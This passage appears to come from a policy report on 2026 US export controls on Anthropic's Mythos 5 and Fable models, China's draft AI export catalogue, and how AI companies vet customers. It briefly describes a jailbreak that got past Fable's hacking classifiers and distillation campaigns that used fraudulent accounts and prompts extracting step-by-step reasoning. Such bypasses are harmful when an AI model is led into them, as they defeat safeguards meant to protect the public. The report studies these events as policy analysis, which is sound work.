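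Neither side's account explains why the order included Mythos 5. Amazon's finding concerned Fable, and Anthropic had never offered Mythos 5 to the public. A third explanation, fear of Chinese access, fits better. Albergotti (2026) reported in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* that the administration acted partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. The Washington Post reported that the National Security Agency had been pressing for emergency export controls before Fable came out. Fear of Chinese access would also account for Lutnick's choice of the military-intelligence rule as a legal ground, since that rule has little to do with a jailbreak. The evidence for this explanation comes from anonymous sources, as does most of the evidence for the others. Still, the bypass seems to have prompted the order without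 being the whole reason for it.

### What users lost

Fable had been available for three days. Anthropic described it as "deployed to hundreds of millions of people", a figure that probably includes people who could have used it but hadn't. On June 14, technology and security executives from companies including Adobe, Zoom and Google asked the government to lift the ban. Reuters counted more than 80 of them and Bloomberg more than 100. They wrote that the order had "taken the best models away from defenders", as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers*.

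That complaint is strongest for the Glasswing partners who lost Mythos 5. Fable's classifiers were designed to block searches for vulnerabilities, so security teams can't have relied on it much for that work. Losing Fable most affected people who had begun to use it for ordinary programming and other general tasks, and they could go back to Opus 4.8.

Legion, the company with developers in Canada that sued the government on June 23, was one of those customers. It is based in San Jose and builds drafting and case-management tools for attorneys on Anthropic's models (The Next Web, 2026). Legion claimed a contractual right to use Fable and said it had "instantaneously" lost the tool at the centre of its development, according to The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026). It called the harm "immediate, irreparable and existential", arguing that a company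 in such a fast-moving market can never recover lost time.

Legion would have had trouble proving existential harm from losing Fable, which was only three days old when it became unavailable. No court had to decide the question, because Legion dropped the suit after Anthropic restored access, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, a notice from the firm that represented Legion. The case does show how a nationality rule affects an American employer. Even if Anthropic had been able to sort its users by nationality that night, some members of Legion's development team would have been able to use the company's main tool and others would not.

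Sorting users in that way would require data that AI companies did not routinely hold. According to PPC Land's *Anthropic's new privacy policy adds biometric checks to Claude accounts*, Anthropic published a new privacy policy on June 8, four days before the letter. The policy took effect on July 8. HSF Kramer wrote that Anthropic changed the policy during the ban to say that it may collect data on citizenship and nationality, presumably to comply with the order, but the publication date suggests otherwise. The summary of changes in Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy* mentions checks of age and identity but not nationality.

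The policy does let Anthropic ask some users for a government identity document and a selfie, and a passport shows nationality whatever the reason for the check. But the changes apply only to consumer accounts, not to business customers or developers who use the API, so they would not have helped with a company like Legion. Those customers would have to do much of the checking themselves, as Greenberg Traurig had warned.

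### Approved users, at two companies

Anthropic's senior technical staff went to Washington that weekend and met Commerce Department officials on Monday, June 15. By Tuesday the talks had stalled. Officials were reportedly insisting on safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many security experts say no developer knows how to build. On June 18 Politico reported that the two sides were working on a more achievable deal, which would restore access and include a joint framework for judging when a jailbreak was serious.

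Lutnick partly lifted the ban on June 26. In a second letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), he removed the licence requirement for sharing Mythos 5 with organisations listed in an annex and with "their foreign national employees". Anthropic's own foreign employees could also use the model again. The list held more than 100 US institutions, including major companies and government agencies, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Many were already Glasswing partners. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time" and kept the controls on Fable.

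So access to Mythos 5 now depended more on a person's employer than on their nationality. An Indian engineer could use the model at a listed bank but not at an unlisted firm. This was much easier for Anthropic to apply, because it knows which organisation holds an account even when it doesn't know who is typing. But it is hard to reconcile with the letter of June 12. If officials were content for foreigners to use the less restricted of the two models once a trusted American institution employed them, the risk can hardly have been foreign nationality itself. The change also left foreign organisations with no way to get access, including those that had been on the list of 111.

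Meanwhile, the weaker model stayed off the market, so ordinary users waited longest for the version with the most safeguards. There was some logic to this, since a short list of known institutions is easier to monitor than the general public.

On the same day, OpenAI released its new model, GPT-5.6, to only a small group of partners. The administration had asked it to stagger the release and begin with approved organisations while officials looked into security concerns. According to Mayer Brown, OpenAI announced that it had told the government about the partners' participation and called the arrangement a "short-term step" towards broader availability "in the coming weeks". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was less positive on X, writing, "This isn't quite the process that we think is optimal" (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*).

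The request to OpenAI was not an export control, since it imposed no licence requirement and delayed access for everyone. It went further in one respect than the letter to Anthropic, which on paper did not restrict American users. OpenAI was free to decline, but it had just watched the government force its closest competitor to withdraw its best product in an afternoon. HSF Kramer therefore asked how voluntary the review under the June 2 order really was. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* called the directive to Anthropic the "mandatory preclearance regime" that the executive order had disclaimed. That fairly describes the effect, but Commerce acted under export law after the release, and the executive order had not removed any of its export powers.

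### The terms of the return

On June 30, Lutnick withdrew the June 12 controls altogether. Anthropic reopened Fable to users around the world the next day, 19 days after it shut the model down.

The withdrawal came with conditions. In a letter seen by Reuters, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, report malicious activity to the government, and cooperate with officials on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models. Commerce could bring back the controls if the company broke these commitments or if circumstances changed.

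Anthropic's own list of promises was more detailed. Before it releases a model that materially advances the frontier in an area relevant to national security, it will give designated officials early access to the model and its safeguards, and provide staff to help test both. It will tell the government about significant jailbreaks and share its reports on misuse before publishing them. It will set aside staff and computing power for joint research, and work with the government and other developers on a shared, voluntary security standard. Some of this continued nearly two years of earlier cooperation. On the night of the shutdown, the company had said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, as long as it used a transparent process set by statute. The agreement Anthropic accepted on June 30 was instead with one department, and was backed by a power whose legal basis remained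 in dispute.

The most concrete change to Fable was a new classifier, which Anthropic says blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 percent of the time. When it blocks a request, Fable passes the question to Opus 4.8 and tells the user. But the classifier also interrupts harmless programming work more often. In Anthropic's own tests, Opus 4.8 could find the same vulnerabilities, so the classifier probably did more to settle the dispute than to keep attackers from finding them.

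Anthropic also began drafting a common scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score each jailbreak on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much skill it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. If Anthropic's tests are right, Amazon's finding would score close to zero on the first measure, so Anthropic had good reason to propose it. Comparison with existing tools is still a sensible place to start when judging whether a restriction will keep a capability out of foreign hands. The Export Control Reform Act already provides for a similar comparison with what is available abroad.

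Foreign users got Fable back on the same day as Americans. When Anthropic announced the end of the controls on June 30, however, it had restored Mythos 5 only to a set of US organisations. It no longer needed a licence to share the model with its other Glasswing partners, in the US and abroad, but it was still coordinating with the government about them.

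## Which AI technology does China keep from leaving the country?

The American order of June 2026 stopped foreigners from using two models. The controls China's government proposed on October 16 would instead let foreigners keep using restricted Chinese models over the internet, but a Chinese company would need a licence to install one on a foreign customer's computers. Most of the proposal concerns possession and know-how rather than use.

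### The catalogue and TikTok

The proposal would add to an existing list, the Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export, which China's commerce and science ministries have revised several times since 2001. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes it as one of three main lists of what China controls. The other two cover dual-use items. Nobody may export the technologies in the catalogue's first part, and companies need permission to export those in the second, which is much longer. Other laws and regulations cover how officials decide whether to give permission.

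Every entry has a code, a name and "control points" that describe what it covers. The code gives the year, the industry and a serial number, and ends in J if the technology is banned or X if it is restricted, according to CSET's translation of the 2025 version.

In August 2020, the Trump administration was pressing ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, to sell the app's American business. On August 28 the two ministries added to the catalogue "personalized push technology", which uses data about people to choose what to show each of them. According to IT Architects Alliance's *Will TikTok's Core Algorithm Face Export Bans?*, the new entry could keep TikTok's core algorithm from leaving China, and experts advised ByteDance to pause its negotiations and go through licensing first. The ministries had not forbidden the sale, but ByteDance now probably needed Beijing's permission to hand over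 the algorithm that made TikTok valuable, which it had built before the restriction existed.

### From private talks to a public draft

Officials began closed-door talks about restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models in June 2026, the month of the American order, according to Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls*. The Ministry of Commerce led the talks with companies including the large model developers Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu. The options ranged from light registration for basic tools to keeping the most capable future models inside China. Outlook India's *China Mulls AI Export Controls as Tech Race With US Intensifies* reported that the limits might cover both open-weight and closed models, as well as unreleased ones. TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology* (2026) cites a July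 Financial Times report that the ministry was also consulting companies about training data and chip designs.

The draft that followed was much closer to the light end of this range. It still covers data and chip designs, but it mostly omits foreign access to the models, which was the original subject of the talks. The ministry says it listened to the main companies before publishing the draft. Those companies sell API access abroad, so they had an obvious reason to argue against restricting it, but no public evidence shows how much their arguments influenced the draft.

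### What the draft bans and what it restricts

China's Ministry of Commerce (2026) issued the draft jointly with the Ministry of Science and Technology as Announcement No. 48, *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号*. It proposes 40 additions to the catalogue, of which 23 concern AI, 12 solar power and five biomedicine. The AI entries cover large models, agents (AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks using other software), computing clusters and information processing. The commerce ministry's spokesperson told reporters that 14 of the 40 technologies would go on the banned list and 26 on the restricted list (CCTV News, *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问*, 2026).

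The thresholds are in an annex, and Token Runner's *Beijing's Turn* (2026) quotes several of its entries by code. Stan (2026), in *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*, and Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) describe others. The main AI entries are these:

| Technology | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|
| Large models trained on China's "core data" and then offered as a service | Banned |
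| Agents built mainly for critical information infrastructure, defence or core government work | Banned |
| AI-driven generation and mutation of malicious code | Banned |
| Large models trained on "important data", whatever their size | Licence |
| Large models that meet any one of three tests of scale or ability | Licence |
| Advanced agents (thresholds of 20 steps in a task, 60 agents at once and 200 tools) | Licence |
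| AI-assisted discovery of software vulnerabilities | Licence |
| AI chip design at 14 nanometres or below, and advanced packaging | Licence |
| The technology of clusters with more than 10,000 AI chips | Licence |

"Core data" is the most sensitive class in China's data security law, and "important data" is the second most sensitive. A model can sometimes reproduce parts of its training data, so exporting a model trained on state secrets may also export some of those secrets. That is presumably why these two entries have no size threshold.

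The two hacking entries are harder to apply. Any frontier model that writes good software can also write malicious software, and Fable found vulnerabilities in Amazon's tests. If the entries covered every model with these abilities, the ban on malicious code would prohibit the export of most strong Chinese models, including those the ministry wants companies to publish. The ministry seems much more likely to mean specialised systems and methods.

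A general-purpose model needs a licence if it meets any one of three tests:

- Its developer used at least 10^26 operations to train it.
- It has at least 2 trillion parameters, the learned numbers that make up the weights.
- It ranks in the global top ten on mainstream public evaluations at the time of export.

The first test uses the same threshold the Biden administration chose for its control on closed weights. BIS deleted that control a few weeks after the Chinese draft appeared. A developer can check its own model against this threshold and the parameter test without asking anyone. But it may not know how its model ranks until others have tested it, and it is unclear how to count several versions of one model in the ranking.

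One advantage of the ranking test is that it stops applying to a model once enough others overtake it. A model that is eighth in the world in November may be fifteenth by spring and no longer need a licence on that ground. A test based on parameter count would still cover a model with 2 trillion parameters after it became obsolete. The ministry says it will remove outdated technologies from the catalogue as the field advances, but that depends on officials updating it quickly enough.

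### Where the ministry draws the line

The spokesperson said that however a Chinese company takes its model abroad, the criterion is whether restricted technology moves out of China. Installing a restricted model on computers abroad counts as such a transfer, but selling access to it through an API, an app, a web page or another online service does not. A company that installs the model on its own cloud abroad, where the ministry considers the risk easier to control, can get an automatic licence.

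A bank in Jakarta could use an unpublished Chinese model above the thresholds in three ways. Its staff could send questions to the developer's servers in China, which involves no export. The developer could also serve the bank from its own data centre in Singapore, with an automatic licence. Only running the model on the bank's own machines would make the bank independent, because customer records would never leave the building and nobody could cut off its access, but for that the developer needs an ordinary licence, which Beijing might refuse.

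The Chinese draft in effect adopts the reasoning in BIS's cloud-computing opinions, which the American order of June 2026 departed from.

The ministry also exempts "lightweight" versions that run on a user's own device, even though some weights cross the border when a Chinese model runs on a phone in Brazil. This may matter little, because such versions are usually too small to meet the size tests. A more serious gap is that the spokesperson exempted online access only for *restricted* models, not banned ones. The banned entry on core data concerns models that companies offer "as a service", so a company that had trained a model on core data would be unwise to assume that it could sell API access to foreigners.

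The controls do not cover technology that is already public through open-source release or academic papers. New open releases would need a licence, which the ministry promises to grant automatically and almost immediately. The same treatment would apply when Chinese companies build their own data centres abroad, have chips made there, or do joint research with foreign resources. The ministry also promises easier terms for members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, a body that China promotes.

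China's draft is stricter on open weights than American law, which lets developers publish weights without asking permission. Even when a licence is automatic, officials learn about the release beforehand and have a chance to object.

The two governments also use different criteria. Lutnick's letter depended on nationality, which Anthropic could not check, while the Chinese draft depends mainly on where the technology goes and who ends up owning it. The Chinese rule is far easier to obey, because a developer knows whether it has installed a model in Jakarta without checking anyone's passport. It also leaves ordinary foreign users almost unaffected. But in Keller's terms, it restricts the stronger form of diffusion and leaves the weaker one open.

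### A duty to register

Most of this is still a proposal, but one part took effect on the day of publication. Until the revised catalogue comes into force, companies must register on the ministry's website before they export any technology in the annex. Exports that had begun but not finished by October 16 count too. The announcement gives four situations that require registration:

- transferring ownership of a technology to someone abroad, for example by selling a patent;
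- licensing a technology in China for use abroad;
- a change that makes a foreign entity the owner of a technology in China, or puts one in control of its owner;
- anything else that the ministry specifies by notice.

The company has to judge for itself whether its technology is in the annex. It then reports the exporter, the recipient, the destination, the intended use and the expected price. These requirements suit a sale to one customer but are awkward to apply to an open release, which has no particular recipient or destination and usually no price.

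DeepSeek and MiniMax, two of China's leading model developers, registered within a week. Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV, reported the registrations on October 22. The next day, MiniMax confirmed its registration in a statement to the Hong Kong stock exchange. Token Runner reports that the registration covered the open-source release and overseas licensing of some of MiniMax's models. DeepSeek did not immediately reply to Reuters.

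Some English-language reports treated this as an approval. Stan wrote that the companies had been "cleared" and quoted a translation in which they "obtained" rights to open-source and license their models overseas. Yicai's Chinese-language report, *DeepSeek、MiniMax已完成开源和海外授权使用* (2026), says that the companies completed their registration, the open-sourcing and the overseas licensing, but does not mention officials granting a right. Registration is not a licence, and foreigners had been using DeepSeek's models long before October, as ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) points out. The two cases do show that the ministry expects companies to register open releases and that registering can be quick.

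Public comments closed on November 15, and China does not appear to have published a final catalogue by early December. If it has not, the thresholds could still change and the registration duty remains in force.

### Two versions of Kimi

The Beijing company Moonshot released Kimi K3 as an open model in July 2026. According to Sputnik's *Kimi K3模型跻身全球前列，中国以"开源"重塑全球AI竞争格局* (2026), it has 2.8 trillion parameters, well above the 2 trillion mark. The same report, which relies largely on Moonshot's account, ranks K3 behind only Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol among the models tested. If public evaluations agreed, K3 was also in the top ten that month.

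It is less clear whether K3 meets the training test. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word). But many very large models use a "mixture of experts" design, which sends each token through only some of the parameters. Suppose Moonshot trained K3 on 36 trillion tokens, the figure that People's Daily's *国产大模型引领全球开源生态 累计下载量突破100亿次* (2026) gives for a Singaporean model built on Alibaba's Qwen. K3 would then reach 10^26 operations only if each token passed through at least 460 billion parameters, about a sixth of the total. Many designs use a smaller share, so K3 could well fall short. The result would be the same because meeting one test is enough, but the size test can cover models that the training test would miss.

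K3 therefore meets the definition of a restricted model, but the draft does not restrict it, because public technology is exempt and K3's developer had already released it openly.

K3.1 Pro is a different case because Moonshot published its weights after the duty to register began. People's Daily, which described the release as recent on November 21, calls the model the largest open model in the world by number of parameters. If so, it is at least as large as K3 and therefore above the threshold. Moonshot probably had to register, because publishing weights lets people abroad use technology developed in China, which looks like the second of the four situations, and MiniMax registered for the same kind of release. The article does not mention a registration, but it praises the release, which would be odd for the Communist Party's own newspaper if officials had objected.

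Once the catalogue takes effect, Moonshot will need an automatic licence before it releases a successor to K3.1 Pro. It can still help a customer in Nairobi install K3.1 Pro, since those weights are public. It would need an ordinary licence only to put an unpublished, improved version on the customer's machines, and only if that version met one of the tests. The draft therefore restricts closed models most, although open models made Chinese AI popular abroad.

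### Why Beijing wants these controls

The ministry gives security as its main reason. Its spokesperson said tools for generating malicious code could help someone attack infrastructure, defence or government systems, and would be dangerous in the hands of "non-state actors". The spokesperson also described the revision as routine and not aimed at any country, and noted that other major economies have export controls.

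Security explains the hacking entries and the ban on models trained on core data. It explains the parameter test less well, because the ministry will let companies publish the same models to anyone in the world, including non-state actors. Cui Fan, a trade professor at the University of International Business and Economics, gave a more economic reason in Global Times. He said that some countries restrict China's research while forcing its companies to transfer technology, and that the catalogue helps keep China's most advanced technologies from being "cherry-picked" by foreigners. Other analysts in the same article observed that China used to depend on imported technology and now exports its own.

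The ministries had used the catalogue this way before, when they added battery manufacturing in July 2025. CSET took that as a sign of confidence that China led the world in the field. This explanation fits the solar entries in the new draft but fits the AI entries less well, because the best American models were still ahead of the best Chinese ones. China's clearest lead is in open models, and the draft is most permissive about those. Officials have reason to keep it that way. According to People's Daily, Chinese open models have had more than 10 billion downloads, and developers abroad build their own products on them.

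Reuters gave more weight to the rivalry with Washington, calling the draft Beijing's latest move to limit transfers of tools it considers vital to that competition (*Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*, AsiaOne, 2026). It also thought the exemption for API access could let Chinese developers keep expanding abroad while the government gained more oversight of them. Yuyuan Tantian instead stressed the openness, noting that the ministry had said more about what it would not control than about what it would.

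Both descriptions fit the text. The terms are light for now, and nothing suggests that Chinese open models are about to disappear. But the ministries will have a register of who sends what abroad, a licence requirement for every major release, and the ability to tighten automatic licensing. They changed the catalogue during a negotiation in 2020, so a foreign company that depends on future Chinese releases shouldn't treat the present terms as settled.

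### Founders and researchers

A company can also move technology abroad by selling itself, or by moving its headquarters and staff. The government intervened to prevent this in the case of Manus, an AI agent launched in March 2025. Its Chinese developers had moved their registered headquarters to Singapore and agreed to sell the business to Meta, but China's state planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, ruled against the sale in spring 2026. Agentic Phenomenology's *China AI · 2026-05-02* (2026) reports that the agency relied on the catalogue, which already listed core AI algorithms as restricted, and on rules about foreign investment and sending data abroad. The agency reasoned that the team had developed the core technology in China, the product processed large amounts of user data, and the Singapore company had not fully separated from its Chinese affiliates.

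Under the third situation in Announcement No. 48, which covers some of the same cases, an AI company whose technology is in the annex must now register before a foreign buyer takes control of the company, even if no file leaves the country. Registering doesn't stop the sale, but it lets officials intervene before the deal closes. For a founder in China who hopes to sell to an American company, this may matter more than any of the thresholds for models. It also gives founders a reason to start their companies abroad, before there is any Chinese technology to register. If they did, China would lose some of the know-how it is trying to keep.

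Limits on researchers' travel are harder to assess. Mahajan's essay on an "algorithmic iron curtain" cites China's restrictions on foreign trips by leading AI scientists as part of its main evidence. Neither the announcement nor the spokesperson's answers mention travel, so any such restrictions must rest on other instructions, and it is hard to tell how many people they affect. They would still fill a gap in the catalogue, because export rules can cover patents, model weights and changes of ownership, but experienced researchers take their tacit knowledge with them when they go abroad.

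## How do AI companies decide which countries and customers get access?

American AI companies refused customers from whole countries well before either government wrote rules about AI models. Sanctions law bars them from a few places, such as Cuba and North Korea, but no general US ban stopped them from selling API access in China. They chose not to sell it there, and they enforce such decisions through their contracts and by closing accounts.

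### Country lists and ownership rules

OpenAI publishes a list of the places where customers may use its API. In May 2026, that list, *Supported countries and territories*, had 188 entries. It omitted China, Hong Kong, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba, Syria, Belarus and Venezuela, and gave no reasons. But it included Afghanistan, Eritrea and Myanmar, so OpenAI can't have been choosing countries simply because they were democratic or friendly with Washington.

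Developers in China could use OpenAI's API until July 2024, when the company blocked them. According to GZERO Media's *OpenAI blocks access in China*, OpenAI gave no specific reason, though a spokesperson had said a month earlier that it would crack down on API users in unsupported countries. China's government had long blocked ChatGPT.

If an AI company blocks customers only by location, companies from a blocked country can buy access through subsidiaries elsewhere. To prevent this, Anthropic in September 2025 stopped serving any organisation whose ownership means it is controlled from a country Anthropic doesn't serve, wherever the organisation operates. This includes any organisation more than 50 percent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in such countries. A design studio in Singapore that is 60 percent owned by a Shenzhen company can't use Claude, even if every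 employee is Singaporean. With 40 percent ownership, the studio would be below the threshold, but the broader wording about control might still exclude it. The rule covers organisations, so a Chinese citizen who works for a German carmaker in Munich is unaffected.

Anthropic said that Chinese law can compel companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, and that subsidiaries could use Claude to build products that end up serving the military. It said they could also distil the models and "compete globally with trusted technology companies" from the United States and its allies. This last reason is as much about business as security, although an executive acknowledged to the Financial Times that the rule also cost Anthropic some sales.

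Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025) described Anthropic's restriction as the first time a US AI company had limited sales to China, but OpenAI had imposed its own block a year earlier. What was new was Anthropic's ownership test, and BIS adopted a similar one in its chip rule 14 months later.

### Who got Mythos, and by what test?

Country lists apply to everything a company sells. In 2026 the AI companies also began to choose customers individually for models they considered dangerous. Anthropic did this in April with Mythos Preview, the first model in Project Glasswing. The software developer Simon Willison noted at the time that it was a general-purpose model (Willison, 2026), so restricting it to keep it from hackers also prevented people from using it for unrelated work such as translation and chemistry.

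The launch partners Anthropic named, among them Apple, Google, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, were all American. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. On June 2, the company added about 150 more, in over 15 countries, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). A successful attack on the code of any of these new participants could be catastrophic, and Anthropic estimated that for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. They also had to meet Anthropic's security requirements.

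Anthropic did not publish the names of the new partners or say how many were outside the United States. Capital Brief's *Anthropic expands Mythos to 200 organisations, Australia among new partners* repeats a Financial Times list of countries that includes Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK, eight countries in continental Europe, India, Japan and South Korea, but none in Africa or Latin America. The test may partly explain why those two regions are missing. A water company that serves all of Uruguay has about 3.5 million customers, so an attack on it could be a national disaster and still affect far fewer than 100 million people. A software vendor with customers everywhere passes easily, and most such vendors are in rich countries. Anthropic could fairly answer that protecting the vendor also protects Uruguay, as long as Uruguay installs the fixes.

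In August, Anthropic found a way to share the benefits of Claude Mythos 5 without giving customers direct access to it. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes products that run the model in the background and give the customer only a finished result, such as a suggested patch. Customers can't prompt the model themselves, so they can't ask it to write an attack. This is a narrower kind of use than API access, and even further from possession or know-how.

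Then in October Anthropic opened Mythos-class models to applications. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* now has three tiers:

- Defense Access is for incident response, malware analysis and similar work. Individuals can apply, and Anthropic aims to answer within two days.
- Red Team Access is for organisations that break into systems with the owner's permission. Each may have up to 75 approved users. A small testing firm has to show a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two certified testers and some proof of recent work.
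- Specialized Access covers tests of systems such as power grids and interbank transfers, with up to 25 users. Anthropic reviews every application together with the US government.

An independent security researcher in Nairobi had no realistic chance of using Mythos Preview in April. By December she could apply for Mythos 5.2 with a paid account, a passport and a description of her work. Access to this class of model began much narrower than access to earlier models, then widened considerably within six months.

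People who don't apply for Mythos 5.2, or whom Anthropic refuses, can use Fable 5.2 at the same price. The two differ only in their safeguards, as the first Fable and Mythos did. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists both biology and hacking among the restricted subjects. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that Fable scored 74.6 percent and Mythos 75.3 percent on a test of scientific research tasks. People who are refused Mythos seem to lose very little outside the restricted subjects.

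### OpenAI's trusted access

OpenAI presented its own scheme as more open. A week after Glasswing began, OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) announced that it was expanding its programme to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of security teams. It did not divide them by country. OpenAI wrote that it was neither practical nor appropriate to "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves", and that it would rely on objective criteria such as identity checks. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) contrasted this with the roughly 40 organisations that had access to Mythos Preview.

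The contrast came partly from differences between the products. Most of OpenAI's users got ordinary models that refused fewer security questions, while the specialised model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, went first to a limited group of vetted vendors, organisations and researchers. By November the two companies' schemes looked much alike. Individuals can apply to OpenAI for a tier called Daybreak Blue, but only organisations can apply for Daybreak Red, and they need separate approval to use GPT-6 Cyber. OpenAI considers identity, risk, intended use and "the applicant's ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". The last criterion leaves much room for judgment, so OpenAI too ended up deciding centrally who can use its most capable tool.

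### What can a company find out about a customer?

All of these rules require companies to know something about the customer, and companies have four main ways to find out. OpenAI's *ChatGPT and API services in unsupported countries and territories* describes location and payment checks, and Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* covers documents for people and businesses.

| Check | Data it requires | What it can establish | Main weakness |
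|---|---|---|---|
| Location | The connection's internet address | The country a request appears to come from | Traffic can pass through another country |
| Payment | Card or bank details | The country of the payment method | A reseller can pay on someone's behalf |
| Ownership | Legal name, address, registration number and records of shareholders | Who controls a business | Indirect owners may be hard to trace |
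| Identity | A government photo ID and sometimes a live selfie | That a real, named person is applying | Someone else may use the account afterwards |

Location is the easiest to check because every request includes the IP address where the reply should be sent, and the user doesn't have to provide anything else. But an IP address identifies a connection, not a person. OpenAI warns customers that they may have trouble logging in while they travel in an unsupported country, and that the error can persist after they return home. A Canadian on a business trip to Shanghai may lose access, while an engineer who lives there may keep it by routing her traffic through Tokyo.

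Nationality is a legal status that a company can't determine from an internet connection, so it has to ask for documents, and the usual ones are not enough. Anthropic accepts driving licences, so a French student in Boston could pass its identity check with a Massachusetts licence that doesn't show her citizenship. A passport would show her citizenship but not whether she had a green card, which would exempt her from the June order. To check that, the company would also need immigration records.

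Stricter identity checks also mean holding more sensitive data. Anthropic began asking some users for identity documents in April 2026, and TechRadar reported that some people feared their data might be used for other purposes. An outside company, Persona, keeps the images. Anthropic can open the records when needed, such as to review an appeal, but says it uses them only to confirm identity. The verification programmes also generally require customers to let the AI company retain their conversations so it can look for misuse. A hospital or foreign ministry might reasonably object more to this than to an identity check.

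### The distillation disputes

AI companies cite distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs, as a reason for stricter limits because it helps competitors. They could tolerate some leakage if they feared only an occasional forbidden question. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* forbid all customers, American or foreign, from using its services to train competing models.

On February 23, 2026, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using Claude's outputs on a large scale to train their own models. It counted more than 150,000 exchanges by DeepSeek, 3.4 million by Moonshot and 13 million by MiniMax, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Some prompts asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind an answer step by step, which gives another model more to learn from than the answer alone. Others asked Claude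 to grade answers, so that its scores could be used to train the other model. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved almost half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

These figures work out to fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer might send in a few weeks, so a limit on each customer's questions would have caught little. Anthropic says it found the campaigns by looking for the same patterns across many accounts. It says it traced them to the three companies through internet addresses, other technical data and, in Moonshot's case, details that matched the public profiles of senior staff. The accounts came largely from resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 at once and mixed the distillation with ordinary customers' requests.

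More accusations followed. In June, Anthropic told US officials that operators linked to Alibaba had run the largest such campaign yet. *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* (Ofonagoro, 2026) put its size at 28 million responses. On September 8, the National Security Agency and other US agencies accused six Chinese companies. Three weeks later, OpenAI accused Moonshot too, according to *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026).

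The three companies that Anthropic named in February had not responded when TechInformed published its report, and Alibaba did not answer a request for comment in June (Chen and Zhang, 2026, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*). Chen and Zhang's article instead quotes Tian Feng, formerly of the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who called the accusation an attempt to "kick away the ladder". China's commerce ministry gave the fullest reply on September 9. It said that the American claims were groundless, that developers everywhere, including in the US, use distillation, and that China would retaliate if Washington used the issue to suppress Chinese companies (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*).

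The ministry is right that distillation is ordinary, and Anthropic agrees that developers routinely distil their own large models into cheaper ones. But this doesn't answer the charge that the companies used false accounts to distil another developer's models. Anthropic's evidence is detailed, and Anthropic says other companies saw the same activity, but the evidence comes from a competitor's private records. Not every Chinese developer seems to have taken part. ByteDance's founder reportedly barred its researchers from distilling rivals' models in 2023 and accepted slower progress as a result (Stan, 2026, *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful*). The disclosures don't establish how much the accused companies gained or, as EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* points out, how much Chinese AI owes to distillation.

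Distillation is a better argument for monitoring accounts than for excluding countries. Anthropic uncovered the February campaigns even though it already refused to serve China and had banned Chinese-owned firms five months before announcing them. Those rules work best on companies that buy openly under their own names, such as a Chinese retailer's Singapore office that wants help with customer emails, but such companies seem the least likely to distill. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, describes a method that is even harder to stop, in which a developer needs no account because it buys conversations that other people have had with the model.

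### Should companies be making these decisions?

The best argument for letting developers decide who gets access is that someone had to decide and no one else was ready. Anthropic knew what Mythos Preview could do before anyone else, and in April no law required it to hold the model back. By early June, its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in widely used software, by Anthropic's count. A legislature could not have acted in that time. Developers can also control access more precisely than an export order did in June, because they can give one team access to one capability without changing anything else.

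But a company owes almost no explanation to an applicant it refuses. An October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* listed reasons it might reject an organisation, including the laws of the country it works in and the risk that someone could compel it to hand over access, but the current version has dropped the list. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access "at any time in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that breaks its policies, and rejected applicants may reapply after seven days. A country that a company leaves off its list has no contract to rely on. Paying customers have one, but it excludes liability for losses from a suspension and sends unresolved disputes to private arbitration in San Francisco or, for Europeans, Dublin.

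Competition helps some of those customers, because a testing firm that Anthropic rejects can apply to OpenAI. But neither company serves developers in China or Belarus.

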